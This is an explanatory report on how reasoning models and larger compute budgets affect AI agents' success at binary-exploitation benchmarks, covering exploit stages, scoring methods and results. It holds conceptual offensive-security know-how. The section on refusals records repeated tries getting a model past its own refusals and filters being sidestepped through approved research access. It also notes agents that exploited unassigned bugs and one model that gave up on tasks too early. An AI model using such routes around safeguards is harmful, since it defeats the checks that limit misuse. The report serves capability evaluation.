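# How reasoning models and extra inference compute have changed AI success at binary exploitation

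## Binary exploitation challenges and three ways to spend more compute on them

Binary exploitation means abusing a bug in a compiled program to make it do what an attacker wants. Hacking competitions call this category "pwn", and players long considered it among the hardest to automate. Since 2024, agents (language models that run commands in a loop and read the results) have solved a growing share of these challenges. At the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a contest known for hard pwn problems, models solved nearly the whole set, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026).

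Over the same period, developers trained models to write a long chain of thought before they act, and evaluators began to let agents run longer and make more attempts. Agents may now succeed more often because they plan exploits better, because they search for longer, or because newer models are stronger and get more out of the same compute. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what an exploit consists of and what a larger compute budget lets an agent do.

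### What a challenge gives the solver

Most pwn challenges come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, where players prove success by retrieving a secret string called the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), a set of 200 challenges, gives the model what a human competitor would get: a short description, some files (for pwn, usually the compiled program) and the network address of a running copy of that program. The flag is stored on the server, and normal use of the program doesn't reveal it.

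*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) uses "puffin", one of the easiest pwn challenges in that set, as its worked example. The program reserves 32 bytes for a line of input but accepts a longer line. The extra bytes overflow into a neighbouring variable, and the program prints the flag whenever that variable is not zero. Harder challenges have no such built-in path from the bug to the flag, so the solver has to construct one.

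Benchmarks made from real software differ in how much of the work they leave to the agent. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine inside Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. Agents receive the source code, a description of the bug and an input that already triggers it, so their task is to turn a crash into an attack. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides none of these. Its agents get two compiled versions of a program, from before and after a security fix, and must work out from the difference what the fix repaired. An agent's score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

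### The stages of an exploit

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, divides binary exploitation into five stages. The solver first finds the bug, which in this field is nearly always memory corruption, meaning that some input lets the attacker overwrite or misuse memory the program relies on. Next, the solver triggers the bug with a proof of concept, an input that usually crashes the program. The crash shows that the bug is real, but Wijayadi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which address the attacker can affect, with what value, or when, or whether any later part of the program will use the corrupted memory.

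In the third stage, the address leak, the solver learns where the running program's memory is located. With those addresses, the solver builds a primitive, which is a reliable ability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. The solver then uses the primitive to reach the goal, which in most challenges is to run code on the target and read the flag.

Mitigations, the standard defences in modern systems, add stages to an exploit because each one removes something the attacker could otherwise rely on. Address randomisation hides where code and data sit, so the attacker needs the leak stage to find out. A stack canary is a secret value placed so that an overflow changes it before reaching anything useful, which lets the program detect the overwrite. Each stage uses what the previous one produced, so an attacker who can redirect the program but has no valid address to send it to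 can only crash it.

To measure the effect of these defences, Wang and colleagues took the tasks each model had solved with the defences off and reran them with the defences on. On ordinary programs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fell from 107 successes to 25, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 71 to 10. The defences probably do not account for the whole drop, since an agent can fail on a second try at a task it has solved once. Wijayadi and colleagues made a similar comparison and attribute part of the drop they saw to this variation between runs.

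The order of the stages can vary by target. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation of V8 into 16 separately checked capabilities on five tiers. V8 confines the memory that a script can touch, so an attacker first builds limited primitives inside the confined area and only then leaks addresses outside it. Lee and Brumley still treat each tier as enabling the next.

### The agent loop

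In these tests, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The scaffold is the software around the model that holds its prompts, tools and stopping rules. Lee and Brumley call each round of thinking plus one tool call a "turn".

Agents use the same tools as human exploit developers. Wijayadi and colleagues supply a disassembler and a decompiler, which translate machine code into a more readable form, and a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows the contents of its memory. The agent also has a network connection to the victim, a separate copy of the vulnerable program that holds the flag. Debuggers and network sessions are awkward for a model that issues one command at a time, because both need ongoing interaction. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), the EnIGMA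 agent addressed this by giving the model a debugger and a network client that it could use interactively. In ExploitGym, the agent can also have the target reset to a clean state, which helps when a failed attack has damaged it.

An agent attempting a binary exploitation challenge gets feedback from crashes, debugger readings and the flag. A crash is easy to produce but carries little information. A debugger reading is much more informative because it shows which value landed where, but it describes the agent's own copy of the program, and with randomised addresses the victim's memory will look different. The flag is either right or wrong, so a plain CTF task gives no sign of partial progress. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* provides that sign through a grading tool, which agents can call as often as they like and which lists the capabilities their latest submission has demonstrated.

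### Three ways to spend a million tokens

An evaluator can spend extra compute on more reasoning at each step, a longer run, or more independent attempts, each from a clean start. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) separates these. In its main experiment, each call to the model could use up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and a separate budget of 5 to 30 million tokens limited each whole attempt. The paper calls lengthening one attempt "serial" scaling and spreading compute over several attempts "parallel" scaling.

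In a hypothetical task, a small note-keeping program has a bug that lets an overlong note overwrite memory, and the system randomises memory addresses. An agent with 100,000 tokens, enough for 20 steps of 5,000 tokens each, finds the bug and crashes the program before running out of tokens. The evaluator then raises the limit to a million tokens.

| Where the tokens go | Attempts | Steps per attempt | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
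|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| More reasoning at each step | 1 | 20 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A longer run | 1 | 200 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| More independent attempts | 10 | 20 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

With more reasoning, the agent still interacts with the program only 20 times, but before each interaction it can work out what the last output implied, notice that it needs an address before the overwrite is useful, and compare two ways of getting one. If it has misjudged the program's memory layout, it has few chances to find out. With a longer run, it interacts with the program 200 times, so it can guess, crash the program, check the debugger and adjust. At step 150 it can still use what it learned at step 30, but it also carries forward anything it got wrong. With ten separate 20-step attempts, nothing carries over from one to the next. A bad opening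 idea spoils only one attempt, but if the exploit takes 60 steps, all ten will fail.

The table assumes that every step uses the same amount of the budget, which isn't true of real runs. A scaffold normally sends the agent's history back to the model with every call, and McFadyen and colleagues count that input against the budget along with the model's output and reasoning, so late steps use more of it than early ones. When the history grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Their setup did this whenever the running context passed 130,000 tokens. Compaction lets a long run continue, but it risks losing a detail, such as an address, that the agent needs later.

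The choice of limit also mixes up the three ways. Deeper reasoning leaves room for fewer steps under a token cap, but not under a turn cap. Lee and Brumley cap their agents at 300 turns because, they argue, a cost cap would penalise models with expensive providers and a time cap would penalise those with slow providers. Their argument is fair, but by their own figures output per turn varied about threefold between models, so the same 300 turns allowed some models much more thinking than others. Wang and colleagues instead set a limit of two hours per task, in which, Lee and Brumley note, some models fitted roughly eight times as many turns as others.

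### What the measures count

The solve rate is the share of tasks that an agent solves, and it depends partly on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues require the agent to capture the flag by exploiting the bug they assigned. GPT-5.5 captured a flag on 210 tasks, but they credited only 120 because it had exploited a different vulnerability in the other 90. Counting every captured flag would have made the solve rate 75% higher for the same runs.

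The other decision is how many attempts the agent gets. Success@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, so it cannot fall as k grows. Fujiwara and colleagues allow up to three attempts of an hour each, so their count of solved challenges is a Success@3, whereas Wang and colleagues report single attempts. Wijayadi and colleagues estimate Success@k on 20 tasks from three recorded runs of each. For k = 2, they take every pair of runs, count the task as solved if either run succeeded, and average over pairs and tasks. They add up the cost of all the runs in a pair or triple even when the first one succeeded, which overstates the cost of repeated attempts for someone who stops at the first success.

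Success@k normally lets total token use grow with k. McFadyen and colleagues also compute a version that fixes the total, so each of ten attempts gets a tenth of the tokens. Only this version shows whether ten short attempts beat one long one. Ordinary success@k gives the ten attempts ten times as many tokens as the one, which makes it much easier for them to do better.

A cumulative success curve shows the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token budget. To plot it, the evaluator records how many tokens the agent had used when each attempt first succeeded, so one long set of runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does the same with tool calls by applying lower caps to completed runs. The method assumes that an agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap, which may not hold if the agent has been told its limit and hurries.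 If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator stopped too early. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that a capped budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A failure on one of these tasks may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of tokens.

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeeded. The security firm Irregular proposed the measure, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains why it should fall and then rise as budgets grow. At tiny budgets almost no attempts succeed, so the cost of many failures is divided among very few successes. At very large budgets, the extra tokens go mostly to runs that took a fatal wrong turn much earlier. An agent that costs more per task can still cost less per success. In *CyberBinGym*, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 cost an average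 of $28.11 per task and completed 20 exploits in 100 tasks, or about $141 per exploit. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 averaged $14.90 per task but completed six exploits, or about $248 per exploit.

### What would count as planning, and what as persistence

"Better planning" and "persistence" are useful explanations only if a reader can tell them apart in an agent's log. Planning here means choosing a sound route to control of the program and revising it when evidence contradicts it. In the log, an agent that plans well works on the stages in an order that can succeed, and changes route after a reading that refutes the current one. Persistence means trying variants until one works. In the log, a persistent agent keeps trying the same route after earlier attempts have failed.

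Fujiwara and colleagues describe a failure of this kind of planning. In one challenge, Codex used the bug to take control of where the program would go next, but it had skipped the address leak and so had no valid address to jump to. It had to redesign the exploit from scratch and ran out of time. Planning worked in some of Codex's runs in *CyberBinGym*, where the agent found the bug that the patch had fixed, judged it too weak to build on, and looked for another.

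Retrying an exploit can be productive or useless, and the number of tries does not determine which. In another of the *CyberBinGym* runs, against a program with its defences switched on, Codex had an exploit that worked only with certain randomised memory layouts, so it reconnected until it got a suitable one. In a challenge that Fujiwara and colleagues examined, Claude Code kept retrying an approach that could not succeed because its first step had silently corrupted the program's memory records. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report (2026)* attributes failures on a set of 12 private challenges partly to agents that often guessed when they could have checked in the debugger.

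Persistence and planning can each occur under more than one way of spending compute. A model can use a large reasoning allowance to list variants of one idea, and a long run may succeed because the hundredth step produced a finding that made the agent change its approach. If an agent tries forty variants of one idea, abandons it and succeeds with another, the forty tries are persistence and the switch is planning, though both used the same budget.

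## How solve rates have risen since 2024, and what else changed

In 2024, agents solved very few binary exploitation (pwn) challenges. Shao and colleagues drew 200 challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual hacking contest, and their agent solved about 5% of the 39 pwn challenges, or roughly two. In 2025, *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* introduced an improved agent, CTFAgent, which solved three. By 2026, models were solving nearly every challenge in the DiceCTF qualifying round. Over the same two years, evaluators also changed the challenges, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the rules for counting a success.

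### First tests of reasoning models

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The first human team to solve each task had needed between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours. Four models solved some tasks without hints, but none solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. One of the four was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but Zhang and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, and GPT-4o as the top performers. Their agent kept only the original prompt and its last three exchanges in memory, which may have limited the benefit of extra thinking or extra steps.

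Only two of Cybench's 40 tasks are pwn, according to the task-by-task results in a joint test of o1 that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Human teams first solved the two tasks after 43 and 75 minutes, so no model in the original Cybench study solved either one unaided.

US AISI gave each model ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once (Success@10), compared with 35% for both o1-preview and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three tasks that only o1 solved were all cryptography. Every model failed the 43-minute pwn task in all ten attempts. o1 solved the other pwn task in every attempt. Two of the four older models also solved it at least once, one of them in nine attempts out of ten, so o1 was more reliable on pwn than those two models but did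 not solve more tasks.

In UK AISI's own challenges, o1 failed all ten attempts at an easy one called "my first pwnie", while two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each succeeded once. Both institutes caution that the early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools, and that they had to adapt their agents to it.

OpenAI allowed slightly more attempts in its own tests. The *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, reports that the small reasoning model o3-mini had 12 attempts per challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each. It solved 61% of high-school challenges and 21% of both collegiate and professional ones. Pwn is one of five categories in that set, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for it. The card also lists scores for o1 and earlier models "for reference only", because OpenAI copied them from older cards and had since repaired some of the challenges.

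CTFAgent's developers tried o1-preview on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 mostly easier challenges. GPT-4-Turbo had already solved 73, including two of the four pwn challenges, so to save money they ran o1-preview only on the other 27. It solved 11 of those, but neither of the remaining pwn challenges. With a sample of two, this is only weak evidence that reasoning models don't help with pwn.

The clearest early gain on pwn challenges comes from *PwnGPT* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which tested several models on the same 19 challenges. Given only the decompiled program and a request for an exploit, GPT-4o solved four and o1-preview solved five. With the paper's scaffold, which selects the relevant parts of the program before the model writes anything, GPT-4o solved seven and o1-preview solved eleven.

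*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested only an earlier stage of exploitation, writing a proof-of-concept input that triggers a bug. It used 14 bugs that the organisers of AIxCC, a US government security competition, had planted in the Nginx web server. Each model received the vulnerable code and had up to 15 tries per bug, and it was given the result of each failed try. o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 bugs, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered 10 each, and GPT-4o triggered 5.

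### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests use real software and much stronger models. With standard defences off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of Wang and colleagues' 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models each succeeded on 15 or fewer. The best agent in *CyberBinGym* succeeded on 20 of 100.

| Test | Tasks | What each model was allowed | What counted as success | Best result |
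|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFAgent on NYU CTF Bench | 39 pwn challenges | One attempt of 30 rounds | The flag | 3 |
| US AISI and UK AISI, Cybench | 2 pwn tasks | Ten attempts of 100 messages | The flag, at least once | 1 |
| Peng and colleagues | 19 pwn challenges | One written exploit | Approval by most of five experts | 11 |
| Ristea and Mavroudis | 14 planted bugs | Up to 15 tries with feedback | A detected memory error | 13 |
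| Wang and colleagues | 898 real vulnerabilities | One attempt of two hours | The flag, through the assigned bug | 157 |

As percentages, the results in the last column rise from about 8% to 93% and then fall to 17%, although the 17% belongs to by far the strongest model. They don't give a single growth rate, because the differences between them reflect the tasks as much as the models. The rise from the NYU result is steep if the comparison is with DiceCTF, but modest if it is with Wang and colleagues' result.

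### Better scaffolds and tools

Agents improved partly because developers gave the same models better software. CTFAgent used GPT-4-Turbo with a live network session in place of one-shot commands, a better decompiler, hints for common tool errors and a database of techniques taken from published solutions. On InterCode-CTF, this raised the number of solved challenges from 39 to 73, and from one to two in pwn. When the developers removed the database, the agent still solved two pwn challenges, but when they removed the improved tools instead, it solved none. This is consistent with the case for interactive tools like EnIGMA's, but InterCode-CTF's four pwn challenges are too few to be strong evidence. On the pwn part of NYU CTF Bench, removing either the database or the improved tools reduced the number of solved challenges by only one.

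With its older tools, CTFAgent solved nothing on InterCode-CTF after its fourth round, so a larger budget would not have helped. With the new tools, it solved some challenges after more than 20 rounds, and 82% of its remaining failures on that set came from reaching the 30-round limit. Better tools make later rounds useful, so their benefit can be mistaken for the benefit of a longer run.

Peng and colleagues' figures show a similar interaction between scaffold and model. Their scaffold added three solves for GPT-4o, six for o1-preview, two for Alibaba's qwen-plus and none for its qwen-max. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview added one solve without the scaffold and four with it. The measured gain from changing either one therefore depends on the choice of the other.

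The same paper helps explain why o1-preview gained more. Peng and colleagues tested four skills separately before building the scaffold. In one test, experts supplied the vulnerable function and the other pieces an exploit would need, and the model had to work out how to combine them. o1-preview found a valid route for 14 of the 19 challenges and GPT-4o for 9. o1-preview also located more bugs (17 against 14), but GPT-4o did slightly better at writing the code (17 against 15), which Peng and colleagues attribute to o1-preview attempting more complex exploits. This evidence suggests that o1-preview's advantage was in planning, and that it could use this advantage once the scaffold had removed irrelevant code.

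A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. When Zhang and colleagues added a fuller terminal and web search to their agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose and GPT-4o's fell. Scaffolds also complicate comparisons between companies' models in 2026, because Wang and colleagues ran each model in the coding agent recommended for it, with Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. Claude Mythos Preview also received an extra file of instructions.

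Developers now improve the model and the scaffold together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* credits compaction for the model's better performance on long tasks and announces "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" in the same sentence. If GPT-5.2-Codex scores higher than its predecessor, the gain could come from the model or from compaction, and only a test with compaction turned off would separate the two.

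### Published solutions in the training data

Players usually publish write-ups after a competition, so a model may have been trained on the solution to a challenge before being tested on it. The risk is high for Peng and colleagues' set, because they collected the challenges and write-ups from GitHub, blogs and public training sites. CTFAgent's database may also contain solutions to some of the test challenges, because its developers built it from write-ups of recent competitions.

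In 2024, agents failed about 95% of the pwn challenges in NYU CTF Bench, even though solutions to older CSAW challenges had been public for years. On a quiz built from 1,084 write-ups for the CTFAgent project, GPT-4o answered 88% of the pwn questions correctly when it could choose from a list of answers, but only 49% when it had to propose the technique itself. It had evidently learned a lot about exploitation but often could not tell which technique fit a particular program.

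Later models may be better at making that match, which would make old challenges look easier even if the models were no better at new ones. This distorts comparisons across years more than comparisons between models of the same date. Evaluators have tried to limit the problem by using recent or private tasks. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model that Zhang and colleagues tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may therefore have seen more of the tasks than o1-preview had. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 challenges privately.

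Ristea and Mavroudis argue that their bugs were too new for any of their models to have seen in training. Their argument is strongest for the models from 2024, because the organisers released the bugs and their solutions after the competition's semifinals, and the evaluation includes models released as late as February 2025. But o1-preview, from September 2024, beat all the later models, so published solutions in the training data can't explain its lead.

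Many of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues used have no complete solutions, which makes memorisation less likely. Some of their Linux kernel tasks do have public exploits, and they reject a success if the agent merely reproduced one. Memorisation is also implausible in one case they describe in detail, where GPT-5.4 built a working exploit from a V8 bug that Google's automated testing had reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The agent succeeded with the standard defences off but failed with them on.

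### Refusals, safety filters and giving up

Models sometimes decline to write exploits, and companies also run filters that block such requests. Wang and colleagues avoided the filters by testing under OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security researchers, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 23. The refusals probably had little effect on GPT-5.4's score. It solved about 6% of all the tasks, so it would have solved about two of the 36 if they were typical.

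Filters had a far larger effect. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 went from 120 successes to none. The filters stopped the agent before its first command in 88% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. A researcher without approved access could easily have mistaken the filters' effect for a lack of ability. Companies tighten and loosen their filters over time, so a publicly measured score may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model's skill.

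Refusals can also make repeated attempts look more useful for finding exploits than they are. Ristea and Mavroudis found that o1-preview sometimes refused a task and then solved it on a later try. In those cases, the extra tries helped by getting past a refusal rather than by finding a better exploit.

An agent can also stop because it decides that a bug can't be exploited. Claude Opus 4.7 often did this early in Wang and colleagues' tasks. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task and solved 7, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of the bugs probably are unexploitable, so stopping early is not always a mistake, but the drop from 15 to 7 suggests that Opus 4.7 stopped too soon on some tasks that Opus 4.6 could solve. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to how persistently it will use a given budget.

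### Flags won by another route

Wang and colleagues' rule that only the assigned bug counts also changes how fast the models appear to be improving. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended bug. GPT-5.4 captured 65, of which 54 counted. GPT-5.5 lost a much larger share under this rule, as shown earlier. It captured 3.2 times as many flags as GPT-5.4, but only 2.2 times as many through the intended bug.

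Usually, the agent noticed a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it judged the assigned bug useless and searched the rest of the program for another, in a few runs by feeding the program large numbers of random inputs. Both are real exploitation skills, and an attacker wouldn't care which bug worked, so the flag count is the better measure of risk. The stricter count better measures whether a model has improved at turning a particular crash into an attack, because an easier bug nearby can let the agent skip the hard part of the task.

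The stricter count depends on reliably identifying which bug each successful run exploited. Wang and colleagues had AI agents read the runs and make that judgment, then compared the agents' verdicts with those of human experts on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56. Ordinary CTF scoring has no such check because any route to the flag earns the point, so solve rates on NYU CTF Bench and Cybench may include an unknown number of unintended solutions.

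Peng and colleagues' scoring was also lenient because their experts overlooked some errors in the generated code, including wrong memory offsets, which would make the exploit fail if run as written. Getting offsets right is a large part of the difficulty in pwn, and an agent usually does it by checking a debugger and trying again. The 11 solves by o1-preview therefore measure how often it chose a workable approach and overstate how often it produced a working exploit.

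### Comparisons that can separate reasoning from budget

A comparison can show the effect of reasoning or budget only if it holds the tasks, scaffold, scoring and number of attempts fixed. Peng and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and o1-preview comes close, and it is the only early one made up entirely of pwn challenges. The reasoning model, o1-preview, solved one more challenge than GPT-4o without the scaffold and four more with it. The sample is small, and both models benefited from public solutions and generous scoring.

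Ristea and Mavroudis also gave every model the same bugs and the same maximum number of tries, though they had to make a minor change to how o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet submitted their answers. The four highest-scoring models were all reasoning models, which suggests that reasoning helps models trigger a bug. The test did not measure the later stages, where Peng and colleagues found the biggest gap between the models.

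US AISI's test shows the effect of extra attempts because it reports single-attempt and ten-attempt results for the same runs. Across all of Cybench, o1 scored 34.5% on an average single attempt and 45% when one success in ten attempts was enough. Models solved only one of the two pwn tasks. o1 solved it on every attempt, so extra attempts made no difference, but they did help an older model that succeeded only once in ten. Repeated attempts help most when a model can solve a task but rarely does, and two pwn tasks are too few to show how common this is.

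Extra tries helped less in two other studies. Ristea and Mavroudis allowed five tries in a row before a fresh start because they found no benefit from more in preliminary tests. Peng and colleagues had qwen-plus revise its failed exploits in response to error messages. In 30 attempts, it got three broken scripts to run but never turned an unworkable approach into a workable one. Both findings concern models from 2024 and early 2025, and qwen-plus was weak even then, so they are poor guides to what agents do with long runs in 2026.

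CTFAgent's test of o1-preview is much less informative because it included only challenges that GPT-4-Turbo had failed, so it can't show whether o1-preview would have failed some that GPT-4-Turbo solved. OpenAI's comparison of o3-mini with o1 used different versions of the challenges and mixed pwn with four other categories.

Of the 2026 results, Wang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 is the most tightly controlled. Both models ran in Codex on the same tasks with the same two-hour limit, and GPT-5.5 had more than twice as many successes. GPT-5.5 averaged 375 model calls per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 444, so the gain did not come from taking more steps. The comparison can't show whether GPT-5.5 planned better, knew more or wasted fewer steps.

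None of these studies varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in how long they think, so a gap between them is only indirect evidence about the effect of reasoning. Being a reasoning model also doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, was given the same 14 bugs and the same 15 tries as o1-preview but triggered only one bug.

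## The case that better reasoning produces the gains

The stages of an exploit depend on one another, so a model that cannot work out how to turn a particular crash into a primitive gets no further, and a larger compute budget only produces more failures at the same stage. On this view, solve rates have risen because newer models can devise steps that older models could not. In Peng and colleagues' test, o1-preview was better than GPT-4o at finding a workable route, which fits this account.

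### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exploit has five stages and a model completes each stage it reaches 80% of the time. The model then completes all five in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its attempts. At 90% per stage, the figure is 59%. A fairly small improvement at each stage nearly doubles the solve rate, and the relative gain is larger for exploits with more stages.

Repeated attempts also raise the solve rate. With an 80% chance of passing each stage, three independent attempts produce at least one full success 70% of the time, which beats a single attempt by the better model. A longer run could do better, because the agent can retry a failed stage without repeating the earlier ones. With two independent tries at every stage, each stage succeeds 96% of the time and the whole chain 82%. The need to complete several stages in a row therefore doesn't by itself favour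 reasoning over search.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the model cannot complete one stage. The table compares a stage that the model completes 5% of the time with one that it never completes.

| Chance of completing each stage | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at all five | 59% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 80% at all five | 33% | 70% | Almost 100% |
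| 80% at four, 5% at one | 2% | 6% | 87% |
| 80% at four, 0% at one | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No number of attempts helps in the last row, but in the row above it the model would succeed with enough attempts. After three attempts, though, the two rows look almost identical, so an evaluator who sees three failures can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or just rarely succeeds. The case for reasoning depends on evidence that some abilities really are missing, or appear so rarely that no realistic budget would reveal them.

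### How ExploitBench grades an attempt

The best evidence of this kind comes from *ExploitBench*, because it records how far a failed attempt got. Lee and Brumley built it from 41 real V8 bugs and left the engine's standard defences on. The agent receives the source code, the patch and a short description of the bug, but no input that triggers it.

The 16 graded capabilities, which the paper calls flags, fall into five tiers numbered from 5 (easiest) to 1:

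- Tier 5 has two flags, for running the function that the patch changed and for running the changed lines.
- Tier 4 has three flags for triggering the bug, which the grader checks by running the same input on the vulnerable and the repaired versions of V8.
- Tier 3 has four flags for primitives that work only inside the sandbox, V8's confined area of memory.
- Tier 2 has five flags for getting outside the sandbox. Three are address leaks, and the other two are reading and writing memory anywhere in the process.
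- Tier 1 has two flags, for redirecting the program to a chosen address and for running the attacker's own code.

The grader uses no human or language model judgment. It sets a fresh random challenge for each primitive and runs every submission three times, with memory arranged differently each time. A flag counts only if all three runs pass. This rule excludes exploits that depend on a lucky memory layout, so the results probably understate what repeated attempts could achieve against a real target.

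### Where each model stopped

Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts per bug, with at most 300 turns per attempt. All but Claude Mythos Preview were publicly available in May 2026. The table gives the number of bugs on which each model reached each tier in at least one attempt.

| Model | Triggered the bug (tier 4) | Primitive inside the sandbox (tier 3) | Primitive outside the sandbox (tier 2) | Ran its own code (tier 1) | Average cost per attempt |
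|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, which is not surprising because the patch points to it. The four weakest could trigger some bugs but rarely or never built a primitive. Four stronger public models built primitives inside the sandbox but almost never got further. GPT-5.5 came closest to finishing. On one bug, it got every flag except code execution.

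The public models did best on type-confusion bugs in V8's WebAssembly component, where the relevant code is compact and the route from bug to primitive is short. They built no primitives from bugs in the just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. Those bugs make the compiler produce wrong code but rarely cause a crash, so trial and error gives an agent little feedback, and the agent has to reason through several compiler passes to predict what will happen. Three of Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits used just-in-time compiler bugs, which supports the idea that it had an ability the public models lacked.

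*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes a bug whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built an almost fully reliable one, following a plan that Lee had once discussed with the developer of an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complex. According to Lee, the model used no public description of the technique. Since human experts had already thought of the plan, the case is stronger evidence of the model's ability to carry out a difficult idea than of its originality.

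Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the results to the benchmark's developers to verify, but Lee and Brumley write in their paper that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. Automatic grading makes this less worrying than it would be with human judges, but the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is not fully independent of Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview.

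### Whether 300 turns was the limit

Lee and Brumley conclude that ten times as many turns probably would not have got the public models past the sandbox, and that the limit lies in the models' reasoning. This is an inference from three observations, since no attempt in the study had more than 300 turns.

Mythos Preview finished exploits under the same 300-turn limit, which shows that 300 turns can be enough but not that a weaker model would gain nothing from 3,000. The shared limit also didn't equalize spending, since an average attempt by Mythos Preview cost four times as much as one by GPT-5.5 and seven times as much as one by Opus 4.7.

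Failed attempts also ended after widely varying numbers of turns and did not cluster at 300. This is better evidence, because it suggests that many of them did not simply run out of turns. However, Opus 4.7 apparently gave up too soon on some ExploitGym tasks, so unused turns don't prove that a model had nothing useful left to try.

The paper's remaining evidence for a reasoning limit is that each new capability takes roughly ten times as many turns as the previous one. A steep rise in turns would fit a budget limit at least as well, and the paper's averages show a gentler rise. Mythos Preview built its first primitive inside the sandbox at turn 139 on average and its first one outside at turn 206.

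Those averages do support the paper's conclusion in a different way. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 built their first primitive inside the sandbox at around turn 155 to 172, in the attempts that got that far. They had about 130 turns left, roughly twice as many as Mythos Preview typically needed for the next tier. But the timing varied widely, so some attempts must have reached that point with few turns left.

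### What coaching and repeated attempts changed

Lee and Brumley also ran the test with automatic coaching. The scaffold prompted the agent when it went 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and when it stopped before the limit. The limit stayed at 300 turns, so coaching mostly encouraged agents to use turns they would otherwise have wasted.

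For GPT-5.5, coaching raised the number of bugs with a primitive inside the sandbox from 13 to 22. Its earlier results had therefore understated its ability at that tier, and persistence closed part of the gap. But the number of bugs on which it got outside the sandbox fell from two to one. With coaching, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each cost about 50% more per attempt, yet at the inner tier Opus stayed at 12 bugs and Sonnet fell from ten to nine. Opus got outside the sandbox on one bug, up from none. These results are stronger evidence for a reasoning limit than Mythos Preview's success, because the same models cost more to run and made almost no new progress.

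With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to 8 at the inner tier. Failures in the connection to the model roughly tripled and cut attempts short, so the drop is weak evidence about reasoning or persistence.
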